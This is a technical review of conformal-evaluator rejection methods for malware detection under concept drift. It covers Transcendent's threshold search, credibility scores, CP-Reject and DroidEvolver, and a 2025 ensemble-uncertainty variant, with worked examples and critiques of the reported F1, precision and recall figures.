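The score for the support-vector machine has a flaw that rescaling can't fix. It uses the absolute distance from the boundary, so a malicious calibration file three units deep on the benign side is scored as equally typical of malware as one three units deep on the malware side. A signed distance, negative on the wrong side, would score the first file as less typical. The two versions give a new file the same score for its predicted label and differ only for calibration files that the classifier got wrong.

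The paper's p-value is

$$p = \frac{|\{α \in S : α \ge α^*\}|}{|S|},$$

where $α^*$ is the new file's score and $S$ contains the scores of known files from the predicted class. It lacks the 1 that the standard formula adds to both the numerator and the denominator. Without the addition, a p-value can be zero, and small p-values occur slightly more often than they should. With nine calibration files, for example, an exchangeable new file has the highest score 10% of the time, and the paper's formula then gives it a p-value of 0 instead of 0.1. With thousands of files per class the difference is negligible, but malware is the smaller class in realistic data, and splitting it into ten folds makes it smaller still.

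### Thresholds as a constrained optimisation

Jordaney had already described thresholds that maximise performance under constraints. Barbero and colleagues wrote this out in a general form, with one function to maximise, another to constrain and a limit for the constraint. In their main experiments, the thresholds for benign and malware labels, $τ_B$ and $τ_M$, solve

$$\max_{τ_B,\, τ_M} \; F_1(\text{accepted labels}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acceptance rate} \ge 85\%.$$

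The paper justifies its 15% limit on rejections by the workload it creates. The collection has 259,235 Android apps from five years, or about 142 a day, so rejecting 15% gives analysts about 21 apps a day, well below their estimated labelling capacity of 80. That capacity would have allowed rejecting 56% of the apps, so it does not determine the 15% limit. The percentage also does not carry over to other sites. A company that receives 10,000 files a day could reject only 0.8% of them if its analysts can label 80.

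The figure of 80 reviews a day comes from a simulation, not from measuring what analysts can do. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) simulated a human reviewer by revealing the labels that antivirus products gave files at least eight months after they first appeared. They retrained a detector every week, using 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector found 72% of malicious files without a reviewer, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80. Reviews beyond about 80 a day added little.

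The point of diminishing returns was 80 reviews for one data set, which averaged about 1,200 files a day, and Miller and colleagues expect larger data sets to need more. Their simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the main test. When it recognised only 90% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 5% of benign ones, detection fell from 89% to 82%.

Their system sent the reviewer files that antivirus products had missed and that the detector scored as fairly likely to be malicious. Combined with automatic relabelling of some files, this strategy detected 17 percentage points more malware at a false positive rate of 0.1% than choosing the files closest to the decision boundary. Rejected files are therefore not necessarily the best ones to label for retraining.

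### A calibration on 20 files

In this invented example of the threshold search, an inductive evaluator uses a linear support-vector machine, with ten benign and ten malicious calibration files. Distances from the decision boundary are positive on the malware side and negative on the benign side.

| Files | Distance from the boundary | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, labelled benign | −9.0, −8.1, −7.3, −6.2, −5.5, −4.4, −3.6, −2.5, −1.2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
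| Benign, labelled malware | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| Malicious, labelled malware | +8.5, +7.4, +6.6, +5.1, +4.3, +3.2, +2.7, +1.9 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Malicious, labelled benign | −0.6, −3.1 | 0.1, 0.3 |

Credibility here follows the paper's formula, using signed distances. The classifier labels the malicious file at −3.1 as benign. Three of the ten benign files (−2.5, −1.2 and +0.8) are at least as far towards the malware side as it is, so its credibility is 0.3.

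Rejecting less than 15% of 20 files means rejecting at most two.

| Threshold for benign labels | Threshold for malware labels | Rejected | F1 among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.00 |

The search sets the thresholds at 0.15 and 0.25, which reject the malicious file at −0.6 and the benign one at +0.8. Rejecting the last error, the malicious file at −3.1, would also mean rejecting two correct benign labels, and that would exceed the limit.

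A new app arrives at −0.9, and the classifier labels it benign. Only one of the ten benign calibration files, the one at +0.8, lies at least as far towards the malware side. The credibility is therefore 0.1, below the 0.15 threshold, so the rule rejects the label and sends the app for analysis. An app at +2.2 gets the label malware with a credibility of 0.3, above the 0.25 threshold, so the rule accepts it.

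With so few files, the missing 1 in the formula could change the first decision. The standard formula gives the app at −0.9 a credibility of 2/11, or 0.18, which is above the threshold, so a developer who switched formulas after choosing the thresholds would accept it.

First-quartile thresholds, which Pendlebury illustrates with a drawing of a few points, would be 0.4 for benign labels and about 0.48 for malware labels in this example. They would reject 35% of the files, including all three errors but also four correct labels, because the quartile rule doesn't account for workload.

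F1 ignores correct benign labels, so raising the benign threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 in the example would reject the correct benign label at −1.2 without changing F1. Only the limit on rejections and a tie-breaking rule that prefers more acceptances prevent such rejections.

A team that must keep rejections low can instead minimise rejections while requiring an F1 of at least 0.8. In an Android test with this setting, the inductive evaluator kept rejections below 10%, although F1 among accepted labels fell as drift increased. The minimum must be higher than the F1 the classifier achieves on the calibration data without rejection. In the example, that F1 is 0.84, so with a minimum of 0.8 the search would reject nothing. With a minimum of 0.9, it would make the same two rejections as before.

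Barbero and colleagues expect drift to push a deployed system past the limit it met in calibration, so they consider a rough limit good enough. They advise setting it based on the number of incoming files, the resources available for analysing rejected files and the time until the next retraining.

### Random search instead of a grid

The number of combinations in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of thresholds. With steps of 0.01, adding a confidence threshold for each class raises the number from 10,201 to about 104 million, and using one credibility threshold for each of eight malware families gives about $10^{16}$. A coarser grid is faster but can miss the best values.

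The random search works like this:

1. Start with thresholds of zero, which accept every label.
2. Draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each class.
3. Keep the new thresholds if they give a higher F1 and accept enough labels. If F1 is the same, keep them only if they accept more.
4. Stop after 100,000 draws, or after 3,000 in a row without an improvement.

Random search does well when many threshold combinations are equally good. In the example, any benign threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.2 works equally well with any malware threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.3. These pairs make up 1% of all possible pairs, so random search finds one after about 100 draws on average. If only 0.1% of pairs were good enough, 3,000 draws would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Adding classes makes good combinations harder to find. If each of eight thresholds had to fall within a range of width 0.1,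 only one draw in 100 million would succeed on average.

The search can raise the thresholds only if the classifier makes mistakes on the calibration data. If the classifier labels every calibration file correctly, F1 is already 1, no draw can improve it, and the thresholds stay at zero. The rule would then accept every label on new files, however far they had drifted.

To compare the two searches, Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated on one month of Android apps and tested on the remaining 59 months, using the approximate transductive evaluator with ten folds. Both searches maximised F1 while keeping rejections below 15%.

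| Search | Trials | "False positives" | "False negatives" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | none | 3,529 | 19,486 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Grid | 1,317,520 | 2,187 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Random | 10,000 | 3,259 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Barbero and colleagues conclude that random search performs as well as grid search with about 130 times fewer trials. But the counts appear to have the two classes reversed. If 19,486 false negatives are 8% of the positive class, that class has roughly 240,000 apps. The collection has only 26,387 malicious apps but 232,848 benign ones, so the numbers fit only if benign is the positive class. The "false negatives" would then be benign apps labelled malware, and the "false positives" malicious apps labelled benign.

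On this reading, the classifier without rejection raised 19,486 false alarms and detected at most 22,858 malicious apps, so no more than 54% of its malware labels were right. Its F1 for malware was at most 0.67, not 0.95. Both searches removed every false alarm from the accepted labels, but the random search's thresholds accepted 3,259 malicious apps as benign, 49% more than the grid search's 2,187. This difference is hard to see in the printed F1 because benign apps dominate it.

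Even the removal of all false alarms may be less impressive than it looks, because a rule that rejected every malware label would achieve the same result. Only about 10% of the apps are malicious, so such a rule could have stayed under the 15% limit in the calibration month. If the search also treated benign as the positive class, rejecting correct detections would not have lowered F1. The comparison omits the number of rejected apps, which would show how many correct detections each set of thresholds rejected.

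## 2022: what Transcendent achieved on Android, Windows and PDF malware

In their main test, Barbero and colleagues trained and calibrated a classifier on Android apps from 2014, then tested it without retraining on each month from January 2015 to December 2018. The 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps came from AndroZoo, a repository of Android apps. The classifier was Drebin's linear support-vector machine, and they chose the thresholds with the random search, limiting rejections to 15%.

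This design avoids two biases described in *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of an earlier paper from the same group. Spatial bias comes from an unrealistic ratio of benign to malicious files. Temporal bias comes from mixing up the order of the data, for example by training on a variant of a malware family that first appears in the test period. In this design, about 10% of the apps are malicious, compared with half in Jordaney's test, and every test app is newer than every training app.

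### Four years of F1 scores in one number

A test over 48 months produces 48 F1 scores. *TESSERACT* (2018) introduced the area under time to summarise such a series:

$$\text{AUT}(f, N) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{f(k) + f(k+1)}{2},$$

where $f(k)$ is the performance in month $k$, here F1, and $N$ is the number of months. It is close to a plain average and lies between 0 and 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.6. Three months at 0.6 give the same result, so the figure does not show whether a detector is steady or collapsing. It also gives a month with few apps as much weight as a busy one. Pendlebury suspects that F1 fell suddenly in the last three months because AndroZoo had collected fewer apps by then, but those months make up only about 5% of the total.

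| Labels and type of threshold | Approximate transductive | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, no rejection | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| Accepted, credibility | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Accepted, credibility and confidence | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Accepted, probability | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |
| Rejected, credibility | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Rejected, credibility and confidence | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
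| Rejected, probability | 0.410 | 0.426 | 0.410 |

Without rejection, the detector got much worse but on average remained far better than random guessing. Barbero and colleagues describe it as worse than random guessing in under a year, by which they may mean an F1 below 0.5. But with 10% malware, tossing a coin for each app gives a precision of 10%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of only 0.17.

With credibility thresholds, F1 on accepted labels stayed above 0.8 for two years with the approximate transductive and inductive evaluators. Barbero and colleagues count this as at least one extra year of useful life. The cross-conformal evaluator did best on accepted labels, but it also rejected a few correct detections, which explains its F1 of 0.064 on rejected labels.

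The rejection rate started near the 15% limit and rose slowly each year, to an average of 26.45 apps a day. That is about 19% of the apps if the collection is spread evenly over the five years. The thesis does not give a separate average for each evaluator.

### The rejected labels were not all wrong

From the zeros in the table, Barbero and colleagues conclude that every app rejected by the approximate transductive and inductive evaluators would have been misclassified. The formula for F1 does not support this:

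$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{correct detections}}{2 \cdot \text{correct detections} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}.$$

F1 does not count benign apps with the correct label, so the evaluators could have rejected any number of them without moving F1 from zero. An F1 of zero means only that the rejected apps included no malware that the detector had labelled correctly. Pendlebury also correctly states this narrower conclusion, that all the rejected malware would have evaded the classifier.

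The evaluators appear to have rejected many benign apps. On average, only about 14 of the 142 apps a day were malicious, so if the evaluators rejected 26.45 apps a day, at least 12 of those were benign, which is more than 9% of all benign apps. The detector would have needed a false positive rate above 9% to mislabel all of them.

The comparison of grid and random search used a single month of training data. The following grid search results are calculated from the full counts in an earlier version of the paper.

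| App and label | All | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, labelled benign | 225,874 | 198,060 | 27,814 |
| Benign, labelled malware (false positive) | 3,529 | 2,187 | 1,342 |
| Malicious, labelled malware | 6,518 | 6,518 | 0 |
| Malicious, labelled benign (false negative) | 19,486 | 0 | 19,486 |
| All apps | 255,407 | 206,765 | 48,642 |

These counts rule out the earlier suggestion that the published summary has odd scores because it swaps the two kinds of error. The matrices name the classes the wrong way round, but their totals of 26,004 and 229,403 match the numbers of malicious and benign apps in the collection without the first month. The 19,486 "false negatives" are therefore malicious apps that the detector labelled benign, as printed. Only the precision, recall and F1 in the summary were calculated for the benign class. For malware, F1 was 0.36 without rejection and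 0.86 among the labels accepted after the grid search, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 in the summary. The random search accepted 3,259 false positives, compared with 2,187 for the grid search, so its F1 was lower, at 0.80.

The F1 of the rejected labels is zero here too, yet 57% of them were correct. The false positive rate was 1.5%, whereas it would have to be 9% in the main experiment for every rejected label to be wrong. A detector trained on twelve months of data instead of one could have a different rate, but it is unlikely to be six times as high.

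The rejections were still useful. All 19,486 malicious apps that the detector missed were quarantined, whereas in Jordaney's test 504 of 2,890 were not. Analysts would have received about 27 apps a day, 11 of them malicious. But the detector caught only a quarter of the malware, with or without thresholds, leaving analysts to find the rest. The F1 of 0.86 covers only accepted labels, so it does not reflect that work.

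Nobody has published the corresponding counts for the main experiment. Pendlebury's plots show the share of each class that the evaluators rejected each month. The share of malicious apps rose as the unaided detector got worse, which he takes as evidence that changes in malware cause most of the decay. He describes the share of benign apps only as relatively stable. Based on the average of 26.45 rejections a day, it could be between 9%, if the evaluators rejected every malicious app, and 21%, if they rejected none. Even with an exact share, working out how many of the rejected benign apps already had the right label would require separate counts of false positives among accepted and rejected apps.

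### What confidence and probabilities added

Barbero and colleagues repeated the test with two thresholds for each class, one on credibility and one on conformal confidence. This made little difference to the approximate transductive and cross-conformal evaluators, but the inductive evaluator improved from 0.762 to 0.887. They suggest that confidence restores some of the information lost by calibrating on a small part of the data. Using both requires searching over four thresholds instead of two, so they prefer credibility alone.

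Their explanation is doubtful for a linear classifier, where credibility and confidence depend only on which side of the boundary an app lies and how far away it is. If the nonconformity score uses signed distances, both rise with distance, so a confidence threshold can only act as a stricter limit on the same distance. The improvement would then come from a better limit found in the second search. Chance may also have contributed, since the inductive evaluator depends on one random split.

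Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities barely helped two evaluators and harmed the third, the inductive evaluator. Its accepted labels had an F1 of 0.388, below the 0.405 that this version of the detector scored without rejection. (The baselines for the probability tests are slightly lower than in the table, at 0.456, 0.405 and 0.455, so the labels probably changed a little.) Barbero and colleagues conclude that the statistical support p-values provide is worth the extra computation.

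But for the inductive evaluator, as in Jordaney's comparison, every credibility threshold has an equivalent probability threshold. The search failed to find it, probably because p-values of calibration files spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a classifier's probabilities tend to cluster near 1. If the best probability thresholds for both classes were above 0.99, only one random draw in 10,000 would put both thresholds in that range, and the search stops after 3,000 draws without an improvement. Drawing the thresholds from the observed probabilities instead would remove this problem. Until someone tests this, the results only support using p-values as a convenient scale for the search and don't show that they measure drift better.

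### Changing the size of the vote

The cross-conformal evaluator accepts a label if a minimum number of its ten models, called the quorum, accept it. Barbero and colleagues varied the quorum from one vote to nine on the Android data and computed the area under time for F1, precision and recall. Higher quorums rejected more correct labels as well as more incorrect ones, so Barbero and colleagues advise choosing the quorum on calibration data.

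Suppose six of the ten models accept the label "benign" for a malicious app, and seven accept it for a benign one. A quorum of five accepts both labels and lets the malware through. A quorum of eight catches the malware but also sends the benign app to an analyst. Only a quorum of seven avoids both mistakes, and an operator can't know that in advance.

Raising the quorum tends to reject more wrong labels, but also more right ones. Because the same quorum applies to both labels, raising it tends to remove false alarms and missed malware together, rather than trading one for the other. Barbero and colleagues still recommend adjusting the quorum when either kind of error is especially harmful. A team that mainly fears missed malware could require eight votes for a benign label and only five for a malware label, but the paper does not test this.

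### Windows programs and PDF files

The other two tests used only the inductive evaluator, with the same threshold search and the same 15% limit. For Windows, Barbero and colleagues took 47,888 benign and 69,202 malicious programs from EMBER's 2017 files, trained boosted decision trees on the first five months and tested on the other seven. Credibility thresholds again beat probability thresholds, which rejected many correct predictions. When a large wave of unfamiliar malware appeared in the sixth test month, the credibility thresholds rejected more files without accepting more errors, but the probability thresholds failed to do this.

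This test used the trees' own output probability as the nonconformity score, so here too the gap between the two methods must come from the thresholds the search found.

The Windows data were also easier and less realistic than the Android data. Malicious files made up 59% of the total, and at least 40 antivirus products on VirusTotal had detected each one, so the data excluded malware that most products miss. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the 59% share, but they kept the original proportions because they found no reliable estimate of how common Windows malware is.

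The PDF experiment tested whether rejection also works when the data changes little. It used 181,792 benign and 7,163 malicious documents from Hidost, collected over five weeks in August and September 2012. Hidost describes a document by the structure of its internal objects and merges similar features so that they stay useful for longer. The classifier was a random forest, and the score was the share of trees that disagreed with its prediction. The evaluator raised F1 among accepted labels to 1.0. Probability thresholds worked much better than on the Android and Windows collections but rejected too few predictions.

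The evaluator also rejected some correct detections in two test periods. Barbero and colleagues call these months one and nine, but they must be days, since the collection covers only five weeks and Pendlebury's axes are in days. Barbero and colleagues suggest preventing such rejections by limiting the F1 of rejected labels during calibration. This would protect correct detections but, again, not correct benign labels.

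### CP-Reject and broken exchangeability

Barbero and colleagues also ran CP-Reject, with a random forest of 100 trees, on the first two test years of the Android data. They processed each month as a batch and set the error allowance so that CP-Reject rejected 15% of the apps every month. F1 was about the same for accepted labels, rejected labels and all labels together, so CP-Reject was about as good at finding errors as picking apps at random.

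This is probably because it ranks apps by confidence and does not use credibility. A malicious app that looks unusual for both classes can therefore be labeled benign with a confidence of 0.999. This would be rare if the app were exchangeable with the calibration apps, because a malicious app would then get a malware p-value of 0.001 or less at most 0.1% of the time. Under drift, it can happen to a whole malware family. A credibility threshold can reject such labels.

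Drift can also cause Transcendent to fail. If the new family resembled benign apps, its credibility would pass the threshold. The rejection rate above 15% shows that a limit met in calibration can be exceeded later.

On the Windows programs, CP-Reject was again poor at picking out errors. It did much better on the PDF files, where the data hardly changed, although probability thresholds still beat it. Barbero and colleagues take this contrast as support for their view that broken exchangeability caused the failures. The contrast is consistent with that view, but the Android comparison changed several things at once. CP-Reject used a different classifier from Transcendent, chose the label itself and had to reject the same share of apps every month, however many errors there were. The test also did not check whether CP-Reject made more errors than allowed, which would have measured the broken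 guarantee directly.

### DroidEvolver and learning from its own mistakes

DroidEvolver, an Android detector from 2019, uses a score similar to credibility to keep itself up to date without human labels. It combines five linear models that can learn from one app at a time:

1. Each model scores the new app.
2. For each model, the system computes the share of apps of the same class in a small, fixed-size buffer that have a higher score than the new app.
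3. If this share is outside a range set in advance, the system leaves the model's decision out of the vote.
4. The remaining models label the app by a weighted sum of their scores.
5. The system then uses this label, known as a pseudo-label, to update its models.

According to *ActDroid* (2024), DroidEvolver reached an F1 of 95.27% in its original evaluation on 33,294 benign and 34,722 malicious apps, and lost an average of only 1.06% over five years. That F1 would be lower if malware were a smaller share of the apps. For example, a detector that mislabels 5% of each class has an F1 of 0.95 when the classes are balanced, but only 0.79 when a tenth of the apps are malicious.

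On the data from Barbero and colleagues, its performance was mediocre but steady for 20 months, then fell in the last four. In every test month, its drift check rejected more correct predictions than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the small buffer did not represent the whole population of apps, which would make the shares in step 2 misleading. Training on wrong pseudo-labels then reinforced the models' mistakes.

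Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues examined DroidEvolver's strategy of learning from its own labels in more detail in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. Training on its own wrong labels can make such a system less accurate, a problem later researchers call self-poisoning. According to *ADAPT* (2025), the study showed that DroidEvolver underperforms once the test accounts for biases in the data. *LFreeDA* (2025) notes that the errors spread quickly under severe drift. *MORPH* (2024) found that having people label some of the apps can limit the damage in another system that learns from its own labels. Transcendent never trains on the labels it accepts, so it cannot degrade in this way, but its underlying detector still becomes less accurate over time until someone labels new apps and retrains it.

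## 2025: ensemble uncertainty inside the conformal evaluator

In the Windows test of Transcendent, the nonconformity score was the detector's own probability, so a file the detector confidently mislabels also looks typical of the wrong class. In a paper published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in December 2025, Yumlembam and colleagues changed the inductive evaluator to take its nonconformity score from an ensemble of neural networks. They also chose the threshold with a new criterion that weighs correct labels accepted against wrong labels rejected.

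### From eleven models to one label and one score

The system works in five steps:

1. Train a LightGBM model and ten neural networks on the same files. The networks share one design and differ only in their random starting weights.
2. Calibrate the probabilities on the validation set.
3. Average the networks' probabilities and blend the result with LightGBM's: $p = w\,p_{net} + (1-w)\,p_{LGBM}$. The weight $w$ is the one with the highest F1 on the validation set, 0.5 for EMBER and 0.8 for packed files.
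4. Label the file malware if $p$ is above 0.5.
5. Compute the three entropy scores that Nguyen and colleagues used (entropy of the expected prediction, expected entropy and knowledge uncertainty) from the ten networks.

The calibration in step 2 differs by model. For LightGBM it is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing step function $f$ with the smallest sum of squared errors $\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2$, where $x_i$ is the raw score of validation file $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for malware and 0 for benign. Suppose five files have raw scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are malicious. The second file is malicious but scores lower than the third, which is benign, so the function gives both the average of their labels. The calibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Any new file that scores high enough to reach the top step gets a probability of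 exactly 1, however few validation files are on that step.

The networks get temperature scaling, which has a single parameter $T$. If $z$ is the difference between a network's raw outputs for malware and benign, the calibrated probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

With $z = 4$, the probability is 0.98 at $T = 1$ and 0.88 at $T = 2$. The researchers searched between 0.01 and 10 for the $T$ that makes the validation labels most likely.

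Neither method can reverse the order of two files, so calibrating one model does not improve its ranking of files. Calibration matters here because the blend adds probabilities from different models, which only makes sense if they are on the same scale.

### An entropy score as a nonconformity score

A nonconformity score normally depends on the label under test, but a file's entropy score is the same for every label. The file's credibility is then the share of calibration files of the predicted class whose entropy scores are at least as high as its own.

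As with probability-based scores, a credibility threshold is then equivalent to a score cut-off for each class. For example, a threshold of 0.18 places each class's cut-off where the most uncertain 18% of its calibration files begin.

The entropy scores also use only the networks' predictions, while the label comes from a blend of the networks and LightGBM. Suppose all ten networks give a file a malware probability of 0.99 and LightGBM gives it 0.005. With equal weights the blend is just under 0.5, so the system labels the file benign. Because the networks agree with each other, knowledge uncertainty is zero and the other two scores are only 0.08 bits. LightGBM's disagreement with the networks is a good reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't affect the entropy scores. A threshold that rejects blended probabilities close to 0.5 would reject this file.

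### PriorNet

Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one, so Yumlembam and colleagues also tried PriorNet, a single network trained to imitate an ensemble. It outputs two positive numbers, $α_B$ for benign and $α_M$ for malware, which define a Dirichlet distribution over possible probabilities. The malware probability is $α_M/(α_B + α_M)$, and the sum shows how much evidence the network has. Outputs of (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give a probability of 0.5, but (50, 50) indicates strong evidence that the file could be either, with a knowledge uncertainty of about 0.01 bits, while (1, 1) indicates no knowledge of such files, with 0.28 bits. The training targets were 100 for the correct class of a known file and 1 for both classes of an unfamiliar one. Future malware wasn't available to use as unfamiliar files, so the researchers made substitutes by changing known examples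 as little as possible until another network misclassified them. Such examples lie close to the decision boundary, while a new malware family may lie far from it. On EMBER, the best PriorNet score accepted 443 of 2,021 wrong labels, compared with 233 of 1,496 for the best ensemble score. The researchers attribute this to the lack of suitable unfamiliar data.

### The harmonic-mean threshold

Transcendent maximises F1 among accepted predictions while keeping rejections below 15%. Yumlembam and colleagues object that a fixed limit may lead the search to reject too few predictions and so accept errors, or to reject valid predictions to meet the limit. The second objection is mistaken because 15% is a maximum, so the search never has to reject predictions to meet it.

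Their alternative uses two shares. $A$ is the percentage of correct predictions that the rule accepts, and $R$ is the percentage of wrong predictions that it rejects. For each candidate threshold they compute the harmonic mean on the validation set,

$$H = \frac{2AR}{A + R},$$

and keep the threshold with the highest value. Accepting everything gives $R = 0$ and rejecting everything gives $A = 0$, so $H$ is zero in both cases. A rule with $A = R = 90$ scores 90, while one with $A = 99$ and $R = 50$ scores only 66.

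It is possible to work out what this criterion treats as a good trade. Suppose a slightly stricter threshold would reject one more thin band of files, containing $c$ correct and $e$ wrong predictions, out of $C$ correct and $E$ wrong ones in total. Differentiating $H$ shows that it rises if

$$\frac{e}{c} > \frac{E}{C} \cdot \frac{R^2}{A^2}.$$

When $A$ and $R$ are about equal, the last factor is close to 1. The search then rejects every band in which errors are more common than in the whole collection.

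For a detector that is wrong on 10% of files, this means rejecting bands where more than about one label in ten is wrong. For a detector that is wrong on 0.5% of files, the threshold is one in 200. In terms of Chow's rule, the criterion gives an error the weight of about 10 rejections for the first detector and 200 for the second, so under $H$ a better detector can reject more correct labels to catch one more error. The criterion doesn't account for a site's own losses or the number of files its analysts can examine.

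### The EMBER test, step by step

The first test used EMBER. The paper's tables show 310,000 test files, or 20% of the collection, although its text gives the share as 30%. These are the results for the calibrated blend of LightGBM and ten networks, with a threshold on the probability of the predicted label and no conformal evaluator.

| File and label | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
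| Benign, labelled benign | 133,013 | 16,313 | 149,326 |
| Benign, labelled malware (false positive) | 19 | 679 | 698 |
| Malicious, labelled malware | 148,013 | 11,165 | 159,178 |
| Malicious, labelled benign (false negative) | 77 | 721 | 798 |
| All files | 281,122 | 28,878 | 310,000 |

The rule accepted 281,026 of the 308,504 correct labels, so $A$ is 91.1%, and rejected 1,400 of the 1,496 wrong ones, so $R$ is 93.6%. The harmonic mean of $A$ and $R$ is 92.3%.

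Rejection cut false positives from 698 to 19, or from one benign file in 215 to one in about 7,900. The new rate is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that Nguyen and colleagues give for deployed products, but still far above their preferred 1 in 100,000. False negatives fell from 798 to 77. The error rate among accepted labels was 0.034%.

The rule rejected 1,400 wrong labels and 27,478 correct ones, about 20 for each error. It rejected 9.3% of all files and 11.3% of the benign ones. If the product blocks rejected files until someone analyses them, about one in nine legitimate programs will be held up.

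The rule reduces the total loss only if an average error counts as more than about 21 rejections. With the losses in the earlier example of Chow's rule (1 for a rejection, 10 for a missed malicious file and 100 for a false alarm), the total falls from 77,780 to 31,548. If every error counted as 10 rejections, the total would instead rise from 14,960 to 29,838, and the site would do better to accept everything. Errors are also much rarer than average in the last band of files that the search rejects, which by the formula above contains about 195 correct labels for each wrong one.

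### Probability or entropy scores without a shift

The same detector can feed the conformal evaluator with either kind of score. On the EMBER test files, the results were:

| Rule | False positives accepted | False negatives accepted | Correct labels rejected | Files rejected | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 19 | 77 | 27,478 | 9.3% | 92.3 |
| Evaluator, probability score | 2 | 104 | 35,215 | 11.8% | 90.7 |
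| Evaluator, knowledge uncertainty | 70 | 194 | 55,919 | 18.4% | 82.1 |

With the probability score, the evaluator almost eliminated false positives from the accepted labels but accepted 27 more false negatives. A site that mainly wants to avoid false alarms might prefer this score. With knowledge uncertainty, the evaluator accepted more errors of both kinds and rejected about twice as many files as the plain threshold. It did no better with the other two entropy scores, accepting 267 and 274 errors. Yumlembam and colleagues acknowledge that these scores perform worse when the test files resemble the training files. The missing disagreement between LightGBM and the networks may be one reason.

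Credibility compares a file with calibration files of one class, so without a shift a single threshold should reject about the same share of correct labels in each class. With knowledge uncertainty, the evaluator rejected 18.0% of correct benign labels and 18.3% of correct malware labels. With the probability score, the shares were 8.3% and 14.4%. When the researchers trained and tested the detector on packed files, the shares were 7% and 53%. The paper describes only one threshold, which cannot easily explain such a gap. Separate thresholds for each class could explain it, and so could large groups of files tied at the same probability.

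Yumlembam and colleagues recommend calibrating probabilities as standard practice because it reduced accepted errors. With the plain threshold, these fell from 147 to 96 for the blend with ten networks. Calibration also changed some predicted labels. Total errors fell from 1,622 to 1,496, but false positives rose from 432 to 698, a bad trade-off for a product that must keep false alarms rare. For LightGBM blended with a single network, accepted errors fell from 198 to 119, but rejections rose from 18,710 to 26,310 and $H$ fell from 92.7 to 92.1.

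For the evaluator, the paper's text repeats the plain threshold's counts, 147 and 96, but the table lists 145 and 106, so the benefit was smaller. When the detectors were trained and tested on packed files, calibration increased the number of errors the evaluator accepted, from 124 to 167 for the blend with one network and from 156 to 338 for the blend with PriorNet.

$H$ is also a poor way to compare detectors, because a detector can raise its $H$ by making more mistakes that are easy to recognise. The calibrated blend with PriorNet made 4,149 errors on EMBER, nearly three times as many as the blend with ten networks, and its plain threshold accepted 170 of them, compared with 96 for the ten-network blend. Its $H$ was still 96.0 because the additional mistakes were easy to recognise.

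### Newer files from BODMAS

The second test used the detector trained on EMBER, with thresholds from EMBER's validation set, to label all 134,435 files in BODMAS, which date from August 2019 to September 2020.

| Rule | False positives accepted | False negatives accepted | Files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 954 | 322 | 0% |
| Probability threshold | 44 | 8 | 20.2% |
| Evaluator, probability score | 7 | 13 | 25.0% |
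| Evaluator, expected entropy | 19 | 16 | 34.5% |
| Evaluator, knowledge uncertainty | 21 | 15 | 34.2% |

Yumlembam and colleagues note that the entropy-based evaluators accepted more errors than the plain threshold on EMBER but fewer on this collection. They suggest that unfamiliar data made the scores more conservative. However, the evaluator with the probability score accepted fewer errors here than the entropy-based ones and also rejected fewer files.

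The counts suggest a dataset shift in BODMAS, although the paper treats it as a test without one because the detector's scores stayed high. The error rate without rejection rose from 0.48% to 0.95%, and the share of files that the plain threshold rejected rose from 9.3% to 20.2%. Almost all of the change was in benign software. The false positive rate rose from 0.47% to 1.24%, and the threshold rejected 27.5% of correct benign labels, up from 10.9%. Among malicious files, the false negative rate rose only from 0.50% to 0.56%, and rejections of correct labels from 7.0% to 8.7%. BODMAS differs from EMBER in both source and age, so this test cannot separate their effects.

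If these had been one company's files over those 14 months, the plain threshold would have sent analysts about 64 files a day. The evaluator would have sent about 79 a day with the probability score and 109 with expected entropy. Only the last figure exceeds the 80 a day that Barbero and colleagues assume an average company can label.

### Packed files and a swapped pair of scores

The paper's headline result comes from the third test. The detector trained on EMBER classified packed files collected at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) for *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, by Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues. Yumlembam and colleagues list 109,030 benign and 232,415 malicious files, but their table shows 101,847 and 209,867.

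The paper's summary seems to swap precision and recall. It gives a precision of 98.41% and a recall of 71.22%, but the detailed counts give a precision of 70.8% and a recall of 99.0%. The detector missed only 2,000 of the 209,867 malicious files, which rules out the earlier reading that more than a quarter of them passed as benign. However, it labelled 85,881 of the 101,847 benign files as malware, and its accuracy was 71.8%. The EMBER scores show the same swap, and there the counts match the printed figures exactly once the labels are exchanged.

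The detector labelled 94% of the files as malware. Labelling every file as malware would have given an accuracy of 67%, so the detector had learned little that helped on packed files.

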